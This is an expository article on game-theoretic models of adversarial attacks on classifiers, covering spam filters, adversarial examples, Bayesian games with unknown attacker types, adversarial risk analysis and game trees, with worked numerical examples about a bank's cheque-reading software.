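# Game-theoretic models of attacks on classifiers when the type of attack is unknown

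## What the attacker and the classifier each decide

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "legitimate", or identify a handwritten digit as one of the numbers from 0 to 9. It learns from training data, a collection of examples labeled with the right answers. Most training methods assume that future inputs will resemble the training data. An attacker can break this assumption by altering inputs until the classifier mislabels them. Since 2004, researchers have studied this contest with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. One branch of this work studies a defender who must choose or train a classifier before knowing what kind of attack to expect.

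### One altered digit

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) trained a simple neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and it read 99% of the digits correctly. They then altered the images with the fast gradient sign method, which makes each pixel lighter or darker by a small fixed amount, choosing whichever direction increases the classifier's error. Accuracy fell to 62%. For example, the network correctly read one original image as a 2 but read the altered version as a 7, although it still looks like a 2 to a person.

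The altered 2 is an adversarial example, which usually means an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers to define the term more widely, as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, even if the change is large or the attack fails. (If only successful attacks counted, a classifier's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.) The wider definition suits spam better, because an attacker may add twenty words to a message, which is a noticeable change.

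Adversarial training is the usual way to harden a classifier against such inputs. The defender attacks the training images and then trains on the results with the correct labels, so the 2 that passed for a 7 goes back into the training data as a 2. In symbols, the defender looks for the classifier settings $w$ that solve

$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

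where $f_w$ is the classifier, $x_i$ an image, $y_i$ its correct label and $\delta_i$ the alteration. The inner maximum finds the most damaging alteration no larger than $\varepsilon$. The outer minimum finds the settings that do best in spite of it. Both the limit $\varepsilon$ and the way of measuring size are the defender's own choices, and they amount to a guess about the attacker. Someone who sticks a bright patch over one corner of the image has not agreed to them.

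### Moves, payoffs and best responses

A game-theoretic model specifies each player's available moves and the number, called a payoff, that each player assigns to every outcome. The defender chooses, trains or switches the classifier, and in some versions can also refuse to label a suspicious input. The attacker can alter the input in the ways available to it or leave it alone.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, used these payoffs for a spam filter:

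| Outcome | Defender | Attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam blocked | 1 | 0 |
| Spam delivered | −1 | 20 |
| Legitimate email delivered | 1 | 0 |
| Legitimate email blocked | −10, −100 or −1000 | 0 |

In the simplest version, the attacker also loses 1 point for every word added to a message. Suppose a spam email needs twelve extra harmless words to get past the filter. The attacker adds them, because the resulting payoff of 20 − 12 = 8 is better than the 0 for a blocked message. If the email needs twenty-five, adding them would give a payoff of −5, so the attacker sends it unchanged. Each choice is a best response, the move with the highest payoff against what the other player is doing. The defender has best responses too, and a filter that is best against unaltered spam is generally not best against padded spam.

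The table also shows why many of these games are not zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is not always the other's loss. Blocking a legitimate email may lower the defender's payoff by 1000, but the spammer gains nothing from it. Goodfellow similarly points out that some attackers want any mistake, while an intruder at a face-recognition gate needs the system to mistake him for someone with access, so most wrong answers don't help him.

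If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks, and Goodfellow thinks the defender then usually wins. If the defender commits to a classifier first, the attacker can look for inputs it gets wrong. Goodfellow called this order "extremely difficult" and the main reason the problem was still unsolved in 2018.

A defender who has to move first can still hide which classifier will run by choosing it at random. Suppose classifier A labels 90% of inputs correctly under attack 1 and 50% under attack 2, and classifier B does the reverse. An attacker who knows that the defender always runs A will use attack 2 and reduce accuracy to 50%. If the defender instead picks A or B with equal probability for each input, average accuracy is 70% under either attack, even if the attacker knows the probabilities, provided the attacker cannot see which classifier was picked. A rule that chooses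 among moves with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy.

### Three things the defender may not know

Consider a bank whose software reads the amounts on photographed cheques. A fraudster may be altering some of the photographs.

The bank may not know how strongly the fraudster alters the images, what method he uses, how much he knows about the software, or whether he wants any misreading or only those that turn a 2 into a 7. The attack type covers all of these. Game theorists call this situation incomplete information, and Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, describe it as uncertainty about the structure of the game. In the game in *Playing to Learn Better* (2020), for example, the attacker's type is the amount of alteration in the inputs, which the learner cannot observe. In the standard treatment, the defender starts with a prior,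 which assigns a probability to every type, and updates it as evidence arrives.

Even if the bank knows the fraudster's method, strength and aim exactly, it still cannot tell whether he has altered a particular cheque. This is imperfect information, which Vonk and colleagues define as uncertainty about the history of the game: the player whose turn it is did not see an earlier move. In a diagram of the game, the positions that this player cannot tell apart form an information set. Research into fraudsters in general helps the bank work out the fraudster's type, while examining the photograph more closely helps it judge whether he altered this cheque. The bank also learns something about his type from every altered cheque it catches.

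Games in tree form can handle incomplete information as well as imperfect information. The tree can open with a chance event that picks the attacker's type, and the type then becomes one more move that the defender can't see. The economist John Harsanyi introduced this idea in 1967, and much of the later work on unknown attackers depends on it. Vonk and colleagues are therefore too strict when they write that games in tree form can handle imperfect but not incomplete information.

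The number of attacks is a separate question from their type. The bank might know the type, and even have a reliable test for altered photographs, without knowing whether to expect three bad cheques this year or three thousand. Goodfellow points out that an attacker who finds one input that works can send it repeatedly, so attacks need not arrive as independent events at a steady rate.

The share of inputs that attackers alter affects the choice of classifier because more robust classifiers tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow compared an undefended image classifier with one trained by ALP, a variant of adversarial training, on the photo collection ImageNet. ALP was the better choice only if attackers had altered more than about 7.1% of the inputs. At that break-even point, the gain on altered images times 0.071 equals the loss on clean ones times 0.929, so ALP must have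 gained roughly 13 percentage points on altered images for every point it lost on clean ones. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that attackers are no more likely to target the weaker model. The figure dates from 2018, and Goodfellow warned that measured accuracy under attack is usually an upper bound because it comes from tests with one particular attack, so the break-even share could be higher against a stronger attack.

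### What "black box" refers to

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its internal settings. The attack on the handwritten 2 was white-box, because the fast gradient sign method needs those settings to work out which way to change each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the classifier and has to send it queries or practise on a substitute model.

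The term "black-box attack" is used loosely. For Goodfellow, a black-box attacker has no information about the model, while Rios Insua and colleagues allow such an attacker to query the system. Other attackers fall between no knowledge and perfect knowledge. They may know the training method but not the resulting model, or see the label but not the probabilities behind it. Goodfellow asks researchers to specify exactly how much access they allow in black-box attacks. Rios Insua and colleagues write that perfect knowledge almost never occurs in practice, except perhaps among insiders, and that partial knowledge is the most common case in security.

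Some papers use "black box" to mean that the defender does not know which attack is coming. That is incomplete information on the defender's side, and it does not determine how much access the attacker has to the classifier. A fraudster with a stolen copy of the bank's software is a white-box attacker even if the bank has no idea what he will do with it. Confusing the two can reverse the meaning of a result, because robustness "in the black-box setting" is a strong claim if the defender lacked information but a modest one if the attacker did.

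### From known to unknown opponents, 2004–2013

Dalvi and colleagues were the first to set out classification formally as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Their filter was naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam. It gives each word a score according to how much more often the word turns up in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The attacker's best response is the cheapest set of changes that brings the total back under the threshold. The defender then asks of each incoming message $x'$ which original spam messages $x$ the attacker would have turned into it, and adds up their probabilities:

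$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

Here $A(x)$ is the attacker's altered version of $x$. The classifier now treats a harmless-looking message as suspicious if it is exactly what a spammer would produce.

They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages without an attack and all 481 when the attacker could add words. The filter designed to account for the attacker missed 93 under the same attack. When the attacker replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one 164. These are good results for 2004, but each test used exactly the attacker that the new filter was designed for. They assume that both players know all of each other's costs and payoffs, acknowledge that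 this is unlikely in practice, and leave incomplete information to future work. They also assume that the share of spam in the mail is known.

Dalvi and colleagues had the players take turns, because there were far too many possible classifiers and alterations to solve for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by being the only one to switch. In the word-adding version, play never settled over many rounds. Words that helped spam pass as legitimate in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the attacker stopped adding them, and after a while they helped spam pass again.

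A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek argued that it was unrealistic to assume an attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier, and studied how an attacker could learn enough to attack it. They did not change what the defender was assumed to know.

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models the problem as a game in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. The defender leads. It works out the attacker's best response to each possible classifier, then picks the classifier that does best against that response. Each player has a separate objective, so the attacker's goal need not be the opposite of the defender's. In the paper's spam example, the attacker wants its mail delivered but is penalized for every change to the original text.

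Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on small samples of old email and tested them on later messages from four collections, counting how often one method beat another by a statistically significant margin. The Stackelberg filter with their preferred cost function beat a standard classifier, the support vector machine, 69 times and lost 6 times. It also beat a Stackelberg filter that expected the attacker to do as much harm as possible, winning 48 times and losing 9. Assuming the worst about the attacker's aims therefore hurt performance, although the worst-case filter is also harder to optimise, which may account for some of the gap. Against an earlier model in which both players move at once, it won only 16 times and lost 14. On the collection that covered the shortest period, most methods did about equally well, probably because the mail had hardly changed.

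The defender in this game must still know the attacker's costs, and a single follower represents every sender of email, honest or not, so the model cannot include attackers of different types. In *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade, Brückner and Scheffer, 2013), the learner does not fully know the adversary's objective and instead holds a prior over its parameters. The paper gives conditions under which this game has exactly one equilibrium, and compares the resulting strategy in experiments with a worst-case strategy, the equilibrium of a game without the prior, and ordinary linear regression.

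Großhans and colleagues modelled an attacker whose objective is unknown, but their game concerned regression, the prediction of a number. *Playing to Learn Better* applies the idea to a defender who has several classifiers and meets the attacker repeatedly. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, apply it to a defender who may pick any classifier. They say the literature had overlooked the attacker's unknown objective, which is a little too strong because Großhans and colleagues had already modelled it for regression. In *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi also describe their own 2016 game, in which one learner faces several unknown types of adversary, some aggressive and some mild.

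Rios Insua and colleagues object to game-theoretic models in this field because they treat the players' parameters as common knowledge, even though attackers try to hide theirs. The standard Bayesian game, as Vonk and colleagues define it, only partly removes this assumption. The defender need not know the attacker's type, but both players still share the same prior over types. A bank would therefore have to assume that the fraudster knows the probability it assigns to each type of fraudster.

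## Listing attack types and measuring what each outcome is worth

### Letting chance pick the attacker

A bank facing an unknown fraudster sets up its software based on what it thinks he wants. He acts on what he thinks the bank believes about him, so the bank has to guess that too, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, thought this regress was the basic reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

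His solution was to start the game with a lottery that draws each player's type from a probability distribution both players know. Each player sees only his own type before they play. The bank no longer has to specify an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, because it can calculate them all from this one distribution.

A type in Harsanyi's sense covers more than what a player wants. In his example of two firms competing on price, chance settles each firm's costs and also how much each firm knows about the other's. The bank can treat inside information the same way. Suppose it runs either an old or a new version of its software, the fraudster may or may not have seen details of it, and both sides accept these probabilities:

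| | Informed fraudster | Uninformed fraudster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old software | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| New software | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the bank runs the old software, it knows that it is in the first row, and the chance that the fraudster is informed is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60%. If it runs the new software, the chance is 20%. In general, following the definition in Vonk and colleagues, a defender of type $t_D$ gives an attacker type $t_A$ the probability

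$$P(t_A \mid t_D) = \frac{P(t_A, t_D)}{\sum_{t'_A} P(t'_A, t_D)}$$

If the defender has only one possible type, its starting belief is just the prior.

The attacker's type is usually not the result of a real lottery. Battigalli (2023) points out in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* that the same mathematics covers both a real chance event that only some players saw and a lack of knowledge about the opponent, although the two differ in important ways. A bank that receives cheques from thousands of unconnected fraudsters is close to the first case, because its prior is a frequency that it could in principle count. If the bank faces one determined gang, it has no such frequency to count, so its prior is a degree of belief that the gang may not share.

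### What counts as a type

The most obvious way to list attack types is by method. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, consider a designer who has to choose between two kinds of spam filter and decide which words the filter should look at. The designer wants to know how each option performs without an attack, against spammers who disguise "bad words" typical of spam, and against spammers who insert "good words" typical of legitimate mail. Classifiers are easy to test against a list like this because the defender can run each attack. The defender can then work out which classifier to use, or how often to use each.

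If a model defines each attacker type by its method, the attacker has no decisions left to make. For example, if "inserts good words" is a type with probability 0.5, that probability stays at 0.5 whatever filter the designer installs, although a real spammer would change methods once good words stopped working. To capture this reaction, the model has to treat the method as the attacker's move and define his type by the goal, costs or knowledge that make him prefer one method to another.

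A defender can rank attack types on a scale of strength, such as the number of added words or the largest change to a pixel. This helps when deciding how much accuracy on ordinary inputs to give up for robustness. It doesn't help with attacks outside this scale, such as a bright patch stuck over one corner of a photograph.

When the model includes the attacker's goals, the defender can consider whether he will attack at all and which mistakes he will try to cause. Rios Insua and colleagues distinguish attackers who want particular inputs to get through, those who want to cause enough errors to make the system unusable, and those who want information about the system. An attacker who wants to make a bank's system unusable, unlike a fraudster, gains something when the bank stops an honest customer's cheque.

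Whether secrecy helps the defender depends on what the attacker knows. Rios Insua and colleagues represent this knowledge by the order of moves. In their model, a white-box attacker moves after seeing the defender's choice, and a black-box attacker chooses at the same time as the defender. A defender that lists both attacker types can ask how much it would lose if its classifier leaked.

The number of attack types grows quickly when all four properties are combined. Three methods, three strengths, two goals and three levels of knowledge make 54 types, and the defender needs a probability for each type and a measurement of every classifier against it. The defender can merge types that behave alike and do the same damage to every classifier on its list, because distinguishing them would not change any of its choices.

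### Filling in the payoff table

Each cell of the defender's table pairs a classifier $d$ with an attack type $t$. A simple formula for the payoff per input is

$$U(d,t) = -\big[(1-s)\,f_d\,F + s\,m_{d,t}\,M + k_d\big]$$

Here $s$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $f_d$ is the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs (false alarms, for a filter), and $m_{d,t}$ is the share of attacks that succeed. $F$ and $M$ are the costs of these two kinds of error, and $k_d$ is the cost of running the classifier. If both errors cost 1 and running costs nothing, the formula reduces to overall accuracy minus 1.

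Overall accuracy can hide the damage an attack does. In *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) trained a naive Bayes filter on part of a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 (39%) of them spam, and let a simulated spammer add one harmless word to each spam message. According to the figures in Rios Insua and colleagues, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. Missed spam rose from 19% to 50%, while false alarms stayed the same because the spammer did not alter legitimate mail. (The false-alarm rate is printed as 68%, but only 6.8% fits the accuracies.) If only 5% of the emails were spam, the same error rates would give an accuracy of 92.6% without the attack and 91.0% with it, and the attack would look nearly harmless. It is therefore better to measure the two error rates separately and combine them only after deciding what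 share of emails to assume is spam.

The attacker may also control the share $s$. Rios Insua and colleagues give the example of a spammer who alters some messages and also sends more spam to change its proportion in the mail. In that case $s$ is one of the attacker's choices, and the defender cannot treat it as fixed.

How much each error matters is partly a matter of judgement. Naveiro and colleagues gave the filter 1 point for every correct label and −1 for missed spam, and tried −2, −5 and −10 for blocking a legitimate email. As the penalty rose, their filter blocked fewer legitimate emails and missed more spam. By trying several values, a defender can also check whether the choice of classifier depends on a number that nobody can set precisely.

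The attacker needs a table as well. In the same experiment, the spammer gained 5 points when a spam email got through, lost 5 when the filter blocked it, and lost 0.5 for adding a word.

### Two defences and two attacks

For example, a bank might have two filters for catching altered cheques. Each invented figure is the percentage of altered cheques that a filter catches.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
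| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence A | 80 | 40 |
| Defence B | 50 | 70 |

Let $p$ be the probability of attack 1. On average, A catches $80p + 40(1-p) = 40 + 40p$ and B catches $50p + 70(1-p) = 70 - 20p$. The two are equal when $60p = 30$, so the switching prior is 0.5. The bank should run A if $p$ is above 0.5 and B if it is below. It doesn't need to know $p$ precisely unless $p$ is near 0.5. For example, if the bank is sure that $p$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9, it can choose A without a better estimate.

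At a prior of 0.5, either defence catches 60% on average. A bank that knew the type in advance would run A against attack 1 and B against attack 2, and catch (80 + 70)/2 = 75%. Knowing the type therefore raises the average catch rate by 15 percentage points. At any prior $p$, the gain is 30 times the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, so it is greatest at 0.5 and falls to 3 points when the bank is already 90% sure of the type.

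Real evidence is less reliable than this. Suppose the bank has a test that identifies the attack correctly 80% of the time, and it installs the defence that matches the result. It then catches an average of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74% under attack 1 and 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64% under attack 2. At a prior of 0.5, the overall average is 69%, so the test is worth 9 points.

A bank with no idea what $p$ is can maximize the catch rate it is guaranteed under either attack. Running only A guarantees 40% and running only B guarantees 50%. If the bank picks A at random with probability $x$ for each cheque, it catches $50 + 30x$ percent under attack 1 and $70 - 30x$ percent under attack 2. Both equal 60% at $x = 1/3$, so using A a third of the time is the minimax strategy, which does best against the worst attack. This guarantee matches the 60% at the switching prior because the bank's best choice does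 worst at that prior. A fraudster who picks each attack half the time holds the bank to 60% whatever it does.

The guarantee can mean catching fewer attacks. If the true probability of attack 1 is 0.9, the mix still catches 60%, whereas A alone would catch 76%.

### When the game is zero-sum

If the fraudster wants as many altered cheques as possible to get through and doesn't care which attack he uses, the bank's loss is his gain and the game is zero-sum. Adversarial training also assumes a zero-sum game. In Rios Insua and colleagues' formulation, the attacker's loss is the defender's loss with the sign reversed.

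Money usually complicates this. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 cheques are altered, that each one the bank misses costs it £400, and that each false alarm costs £5 of a clerk's time. Defence A raises a false alarm on 3% of honest cheques and B on 1%. The bank's costs per 10,000 cheques are then:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence A | £9,485 | £25,485 |
| Defence B | £20,495 | £12,495 |

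The switching prior rises from 0.5 to about 0.54, because A's benefits must now offset its false alarms. If only 10 cheques in 10,000 are altered, it rises to about 0.92. If fewer than roughly one cheque in 1,200 is altered, B is cheaper against both attacks, so the bank has no reason to use A.

This game is not strictly zero-sum, because the fraudster doesn't receive the clerk's wages. The minimax mix is still one third A, as long as neither defence is cheaper against both attacks. False alarms add the same amount to a defence's cost under either attack, so they give the fraudster no reason to prefer one attack to the other. The bank can therefore still calculate as if the game were zero-sum.

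That stops working when the attacker has costs of his own. In the earlier example with percentages, suppose attack 2 takes so much work that the fraudster uses it only if at least 15 percentage points more of his cheques get through. If he knows the bank's probabilities, he will still choose attack 1 when the bank uses A almost 58% of the time, and the bank will catch about 67% of his cheques, 7 points more than the minimax guarantee. But if the bank is wrong and attack 2 takes no extra work, he will switch to it and the bank will catch only about 53%. Knowing the attacker's costs also helped Brückner and Scheffer's spam filters, but a defender has to be fairly confident of those costs before relying on them.

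### Where the prior comes from

*Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) lists three sources for the defender's probabilities: past data on the attacker's behaviour, expert knowledge, and "non-informative" distributions that favour no possibility over another. Some researchers have the defender learn a prior by self-play, in repeated games against simulated attackers.

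Past data need correcting for attacks the defender missed. If the bank has been running defence A and its records contain 80 cheques altered by attack 1 and 40 altered by attack 2, the raw count suggests a prior of two thirds for attack 1. But A catches 80% of attack 1 cheques and 40% of attack 2 cheques, so there were probably about 100 of each and the prior should be one half. Fraudsters may also behave differently from the way they did in the records once the bank replaces the old filter.

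Even when every type gets the same probability, the result depends on how the defender draws up the list. With two attacks, each gets 0.5. If an analyst splits attack 2 into two variants that do the same damage, the probability of attack 1 drops to a third, and B becomes the better defence by 10 points, although the analyst has no new information about the attacks.

Experts can be asked about kinds of attacker as well as kinds of attack. In an example from Rios and colleagues, the defender gives a probability of 0.8 to an attacker who can analyse her problem and 0.2 to one whose reasoning she can't predict. She then simulates what each would do 1,000 times. Her better option has an expected payoff of 77, and the other has 15.

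### Simulating the attacker's decision

That example uses adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua, Rios and Banks developed in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009) with counterterrorism and competition between companies in mind. Banks, Gallego and colleagues call it a decision-theoretic alternative to game theory in *Adversarial risk analysis* (2022). The defender works through the attacker's problem from his point of view, using probability distributions for the payoffs and beliefs she doesn't know. This gives her a forecast of what he will do, and she chooses her best action against it. She makes a separate forecast for each defence she might choose, so the model allows the attacker to change methods when she changes her defence.

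Naveiro and colleagues applied this to spam. Their filter handles a message $x'$ as follows.

1. Before any message arrives, the defender trains an ordinary filter on clean data. This gives the share of spam in the mail and the probability of each combination of words in spam and in legitimate mail.
2. When $x'$ arrives, she lists the originals $x$ that a spammer could have turned into it. If he can add at most one word, these are $x'$ itself and every version of it with one word removed.
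3. For each original, she draws a set of payoffs and beliefs that the spammer might have, and finds the change that would then be best for him.
4. She repeats the draw many times. The fraction of draws in which turning $x$ into $x'$ is the best choice becomes her probability that he would do it.
5. She puts these probabilities into the formula below and picks the label with the higher expected payoff.

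$$P(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_x P(x \mid \text{spam})\; P(\text{spammer turns } x \text{ into } x')$$

The last factor here can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas in Dalvi and colleagues' filter it is always 0 or 1 because the defender knows exactly what the spammer will do.

To see the third step in numbers, take a spammer who gains 5 if a message gets through, loses 5 if it doesn't, and pays 0.5 to add a word. If he expects the filter to stop the original message with probability 0.9, sending it unchanged is worth 5 − 10 × 0.9 = −4 to him. Adding "meeting" might lower the probability to 0.6 and adding "thanks" to 0.5, which makes them worth −1.5 and −0.5. He adds "thanks". The defender isn't sure of any of these numbers, though, and with slightly different ones he would add "meeting". If "thanks" wins in 620 of 1,000 draws, its probability is 0.62. (Naveiro and colleagues also assume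 that the spammer likes taking risks, which makes the arithmetic messier.)

The hardest number to estimate is how likely the spammer thinks he is to be stopped, because it depends on what he thinks the defender will do, and that depends on what he thinks she expects of him. This is Harsanyi's regress again. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender models as many levels of the regress as she has information about, then uses a non-informative distribution. Naveiro and colleagues stop almost immediately. They assume that the spammer's estimate is close to the defender's own probability that the message is spam, and use a single setting to control how close.

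Rios Insua and colleagues report that the new filter labelled 91.9% of the attacked mail correctly, compared with 76.1% for naive Bayes. It also beat the 88.6% that naive Bayes scored on mail nobody had attacked, mainly because it cut false alarms from 6.8% to 1.9%. Naveiro and colleagues explain that adding a word took so little effort in the experiment that a spammer would almost never leave an obvious spam email unchanged, so an email that looks like obvious spam is more likely to be an unlucky legitimate one. This depends on spammers being that diligent, and one who never alters anything might find the new filter easier to get past.

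The defender in this test also knew a great deal about the spammer's payoffs. Her distributions for his gain and loss had the correct average of 5 and a standard deviation of only 0.1. Naveiro and colleagues tested what happens when she is wrong about the spammer's estimate of his chances, comparing their filter with a game-theoretic one that treats this estimate as a known number. When the estimate was close to what the defender assumed, the two performed about equally well, though their filter did worse if it allowed for too much uncertainty. When the estimate was further off, their filter did better. Its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout. The comparison did not vary the spammer's payoffs, and he still did whatever was best for him given his beliefs.

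The method is slow. With a vocabulary of 54 words and one added word, a message can have up to 55 possible originals, and at 1,000 draws each, the defender may have to solve the spammer's problem 55,000 times to label one email. If the spammer can change any of the words, there are $2^{54}$ possible changes. Naveiro and colleagues reduce the work by sampling the originals and stopping early when the answer is clear. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) simulate the attacks while training the classifier, so most of the computing is done before any message arrives. This version requires a classifier that can be trained using gradients, such as a neural network.

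### The argument over the common prior

Harsanyi's lottery assumes that both players know the odds, which is hard to believe of a bank and a fraudster who hide information from each other. Rios and colleagues add that, in the standard theory, a game may have several equilibria, which leaves the defender without clear advice. They also object that an equilibrium describes what is reasonable for both sides at once, while the bank only wants to know what it should do itself.

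The dispute goes back at least to 1982, when Kadane and Larkey argued in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that treating probability as personal belief has substantial consequences for game theory. They also argued that the search for "solution concepts" had blurred the difference between how players should behave and how they do behave. In their view, a player forms beliefs about what the opponent will do and picks the best response. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept that people have different utilities but resist the idea that they have different probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person.

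Harsanyi replied to Kadane and Larkey in a comment on their paper the same year. He argued that if the players are rational and expect each other to be rational, anyone who rejects game theory's solution concepts is ignoring important information. Even when players don't expect complete rationality, the theory can help them form sensible expectations. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias mentions an argument for the common prior itself, which is that rational beliefs should not depend on arbitrary facts about who holds them. On that view, the bank and the fraudster should disagree only because they have seen different evidence.

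Harsanyi's reply has less force against adversarial risk analysis than against a defender who simply guesses, because the simulated spammer is rational and has beliefs about the filter. But the defender no longer assumes that she and the spammer understand each other's reasoning at every level. She has to choose how many levels to model, and a spammer who reasons one level further can surprise her.

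The common prior is also less essential to game theory than its critics sometimes imply. Harsanyi's paper extends the theory to players whose probabilities are mutually inconsistent, and Battigalli's definition of a Bayesian game gives each player a separate prior. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects the claim that "anything can happen" once priors differ. But Battigalli still assumes, informally, that the whole situation is transparent to the players, including the priors, so a fraudster may disagree with the bank's probabilities but has to know them. This is hardly more realistic than a shared prior if the bank keeps its fraud estimates secret.

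The spam experiment doesn't settle the matter. Its game-theoretic filter used a single number that both sides knew instead of a prior over the spammer's beliefs. The comparison therefore shows the value of allowing for uncertainty about the attacker, which a Bayesian game also does.

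## Drawing the game tree

A game tree is a diagram that shows who moves first and what each player has seen before moving. A payoff table leaves these out and gives only the value of each pairing of attack and defence. The tree starts from a single position and branches at every move, with a payoff for each player at every ending. Some papers call it a Kuhn tree, after the mathematician Harold Kuhn, who wrote a founding paper on games in this form in 1953.

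### Building a tree in four steps

Suppose the earlier bank with two defences faces two kinds of fraudster. A novice can use only attack 1, while an expert can use attack 1 or attack 2.

1. Place the chance move. The tree opens with a chance event that has two branches, "novice" and "expert", and each branch has its prior probability written on it.
2. Put the players' moves in order. A novice has one branch, attack 1, and an expert has two. The bank moves next, so there are three positions where it might be choosing between defence A and defence B, and six endings.
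3. Join the positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. The bank has seen neither the type nor the attack, so all three of its positions belong to one information set, usually shown as a dashed line or a box. The fraudster knows his own type, so his positions stay separate.
4. Write the payoffs at the endings. At "expert, attack 2, defence A", the bank gets 40, the percentage of altered cheques that it catches.

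In *Lecture 13*, Sakos (2025) adds that every position in an information set must offer the same moves, which is a useful check on a drawing. If the bank could choose A or B after attack 1 but only B after attack 2, it could work out which attack had occurred from its options. The bank must also make the same choice at every position in the set, or randomize with the same probabilities.

Better information for the bank changes only the third step. If the bank could recognize experts but not their attacks, the position after "novice" would become its own information set, and the two positions after "expert" would still share one. The bank would then run A against every novice and be unsure only about which attack an expert had chosen.

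The type comes first by convention, but the analyst could draw it after the bank's move without changing the game, as long as the bank doesn't see the type and the type's probabilities don't depend on the defence. Other chance events have to come at a particular point. If the bank uses the earlier test that is right 80% of the time, the test result is a chance move after the attack and before the bank's choice, and the bank has one information set for each result.

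Whether the filter catches a particular cheque is also a matter of chance. The payoff of 40 replaces two more branches, "caught" with probability 0.4 and "missed" with probability 0.6. This works because nobody moves afterwards. If the fraudster could see whether his cheque had cleared before choosing his next attack, the tree would need both branches.

### Three orders of play

Now suppose every fraudster is an expert who wants the bank to catch as few altered cheques as possible. As before, defence A catches 80% of altered cheques under attack 1 and 40% under attack 2, and defence B catches 50% and 70%. Even with these rates fixed, the result depends on the order of moves and what the players see.

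When the players see every earlier move, the analyst can solve the tree by backward induction. The analyst starts with the last moves, works out what the player would do at each position, replaces that position with the resulting payoffs, and then repeats this for the moves before. Niknami, Sawwan and Wu, in *A Defense-Attack Game under Multiple Preferences and Budget Constraints with Equilibrium*, write the procedure as a short program that calls itself at each branch. In a two-player game, the analyst must compare the options at each position by the payoff of the player who moves there.

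Suppose the bank chooses A or B first, and the fraudster sees the choice before he attacks. If the bank chooses A, he uses attack 2 and the bank catches 40%. If it chooses B, he uses attack 1 and the bank catches 50%. The bank anticipates this and chooses B. This order of moves fits a fraudster who has a copy of the software.

When the fraudster moves first and the bank sees the attack before choosing a defence, the bank answers attack 1 with A and catches 80%, or attack 2 with B and catches 70%. The fraudster therefore chooses attack 2, and the bank catches 70%. This order fits a defender who can collect altered inputs and retrain before those inputs do much damage.

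Goodfellow's example of the attacker moving first is the text CAPTCHA, an image of distorted letters and digits that a website asks visitors to read to keep out automated programs. The website is the attacker here because it tries to fool a classifier, and it moves first because it has to show its images before anyone can train a program on them. Goodfellow notes that programs have been able to read text CAPTCHAs since 2013.

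**Attacker first and unobserved.** The branches are the same as when the bank sees the attack, but one information set joins the bank's two positions. Backward induction fails there because A is better at one position and B at the other, and the bank doesn't know which it has reached. The bank can guarantee at most 60%, by using the earlier minimax mix, which runs A a third of the time.

A bank that moves first can also get this 60% if the fraudster sees its probabilities but not the result of the draw. In that tree, the bank first chooses a probability, chance then picks A or B, and an information set joins the fraudster's positions after A and after B.

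### Why an unseen first move is like a simultaneous one

A tree can be converted into a table, called its strategic form, with a row or column for every plan a player could follow. A plan names a move for each of the player's information sets. When the bank sees the attack, it has two information sets and therefore four plans. "A then B" below means running A after attack 1 and B after attack 2. The figures are the bank's catch rates.

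| | A then A | A then B | B then A | B then B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack 1 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Attack 2 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 |

When the bank doesn't see the attack, it has only one information set, so it can no longer make its defence depend on the attack. Only two columns are left:

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack 1 | 80 | 50 |
| Attack 2 | 40 | 70 |

The table is the same if the two players choose at the same moment, or if the bank is drawn first and its choice is hidden from the fraudster. Sakos makes this comparison with a small tree of his own, where the second player has four plans if he sees the first move and two if he doesn't.

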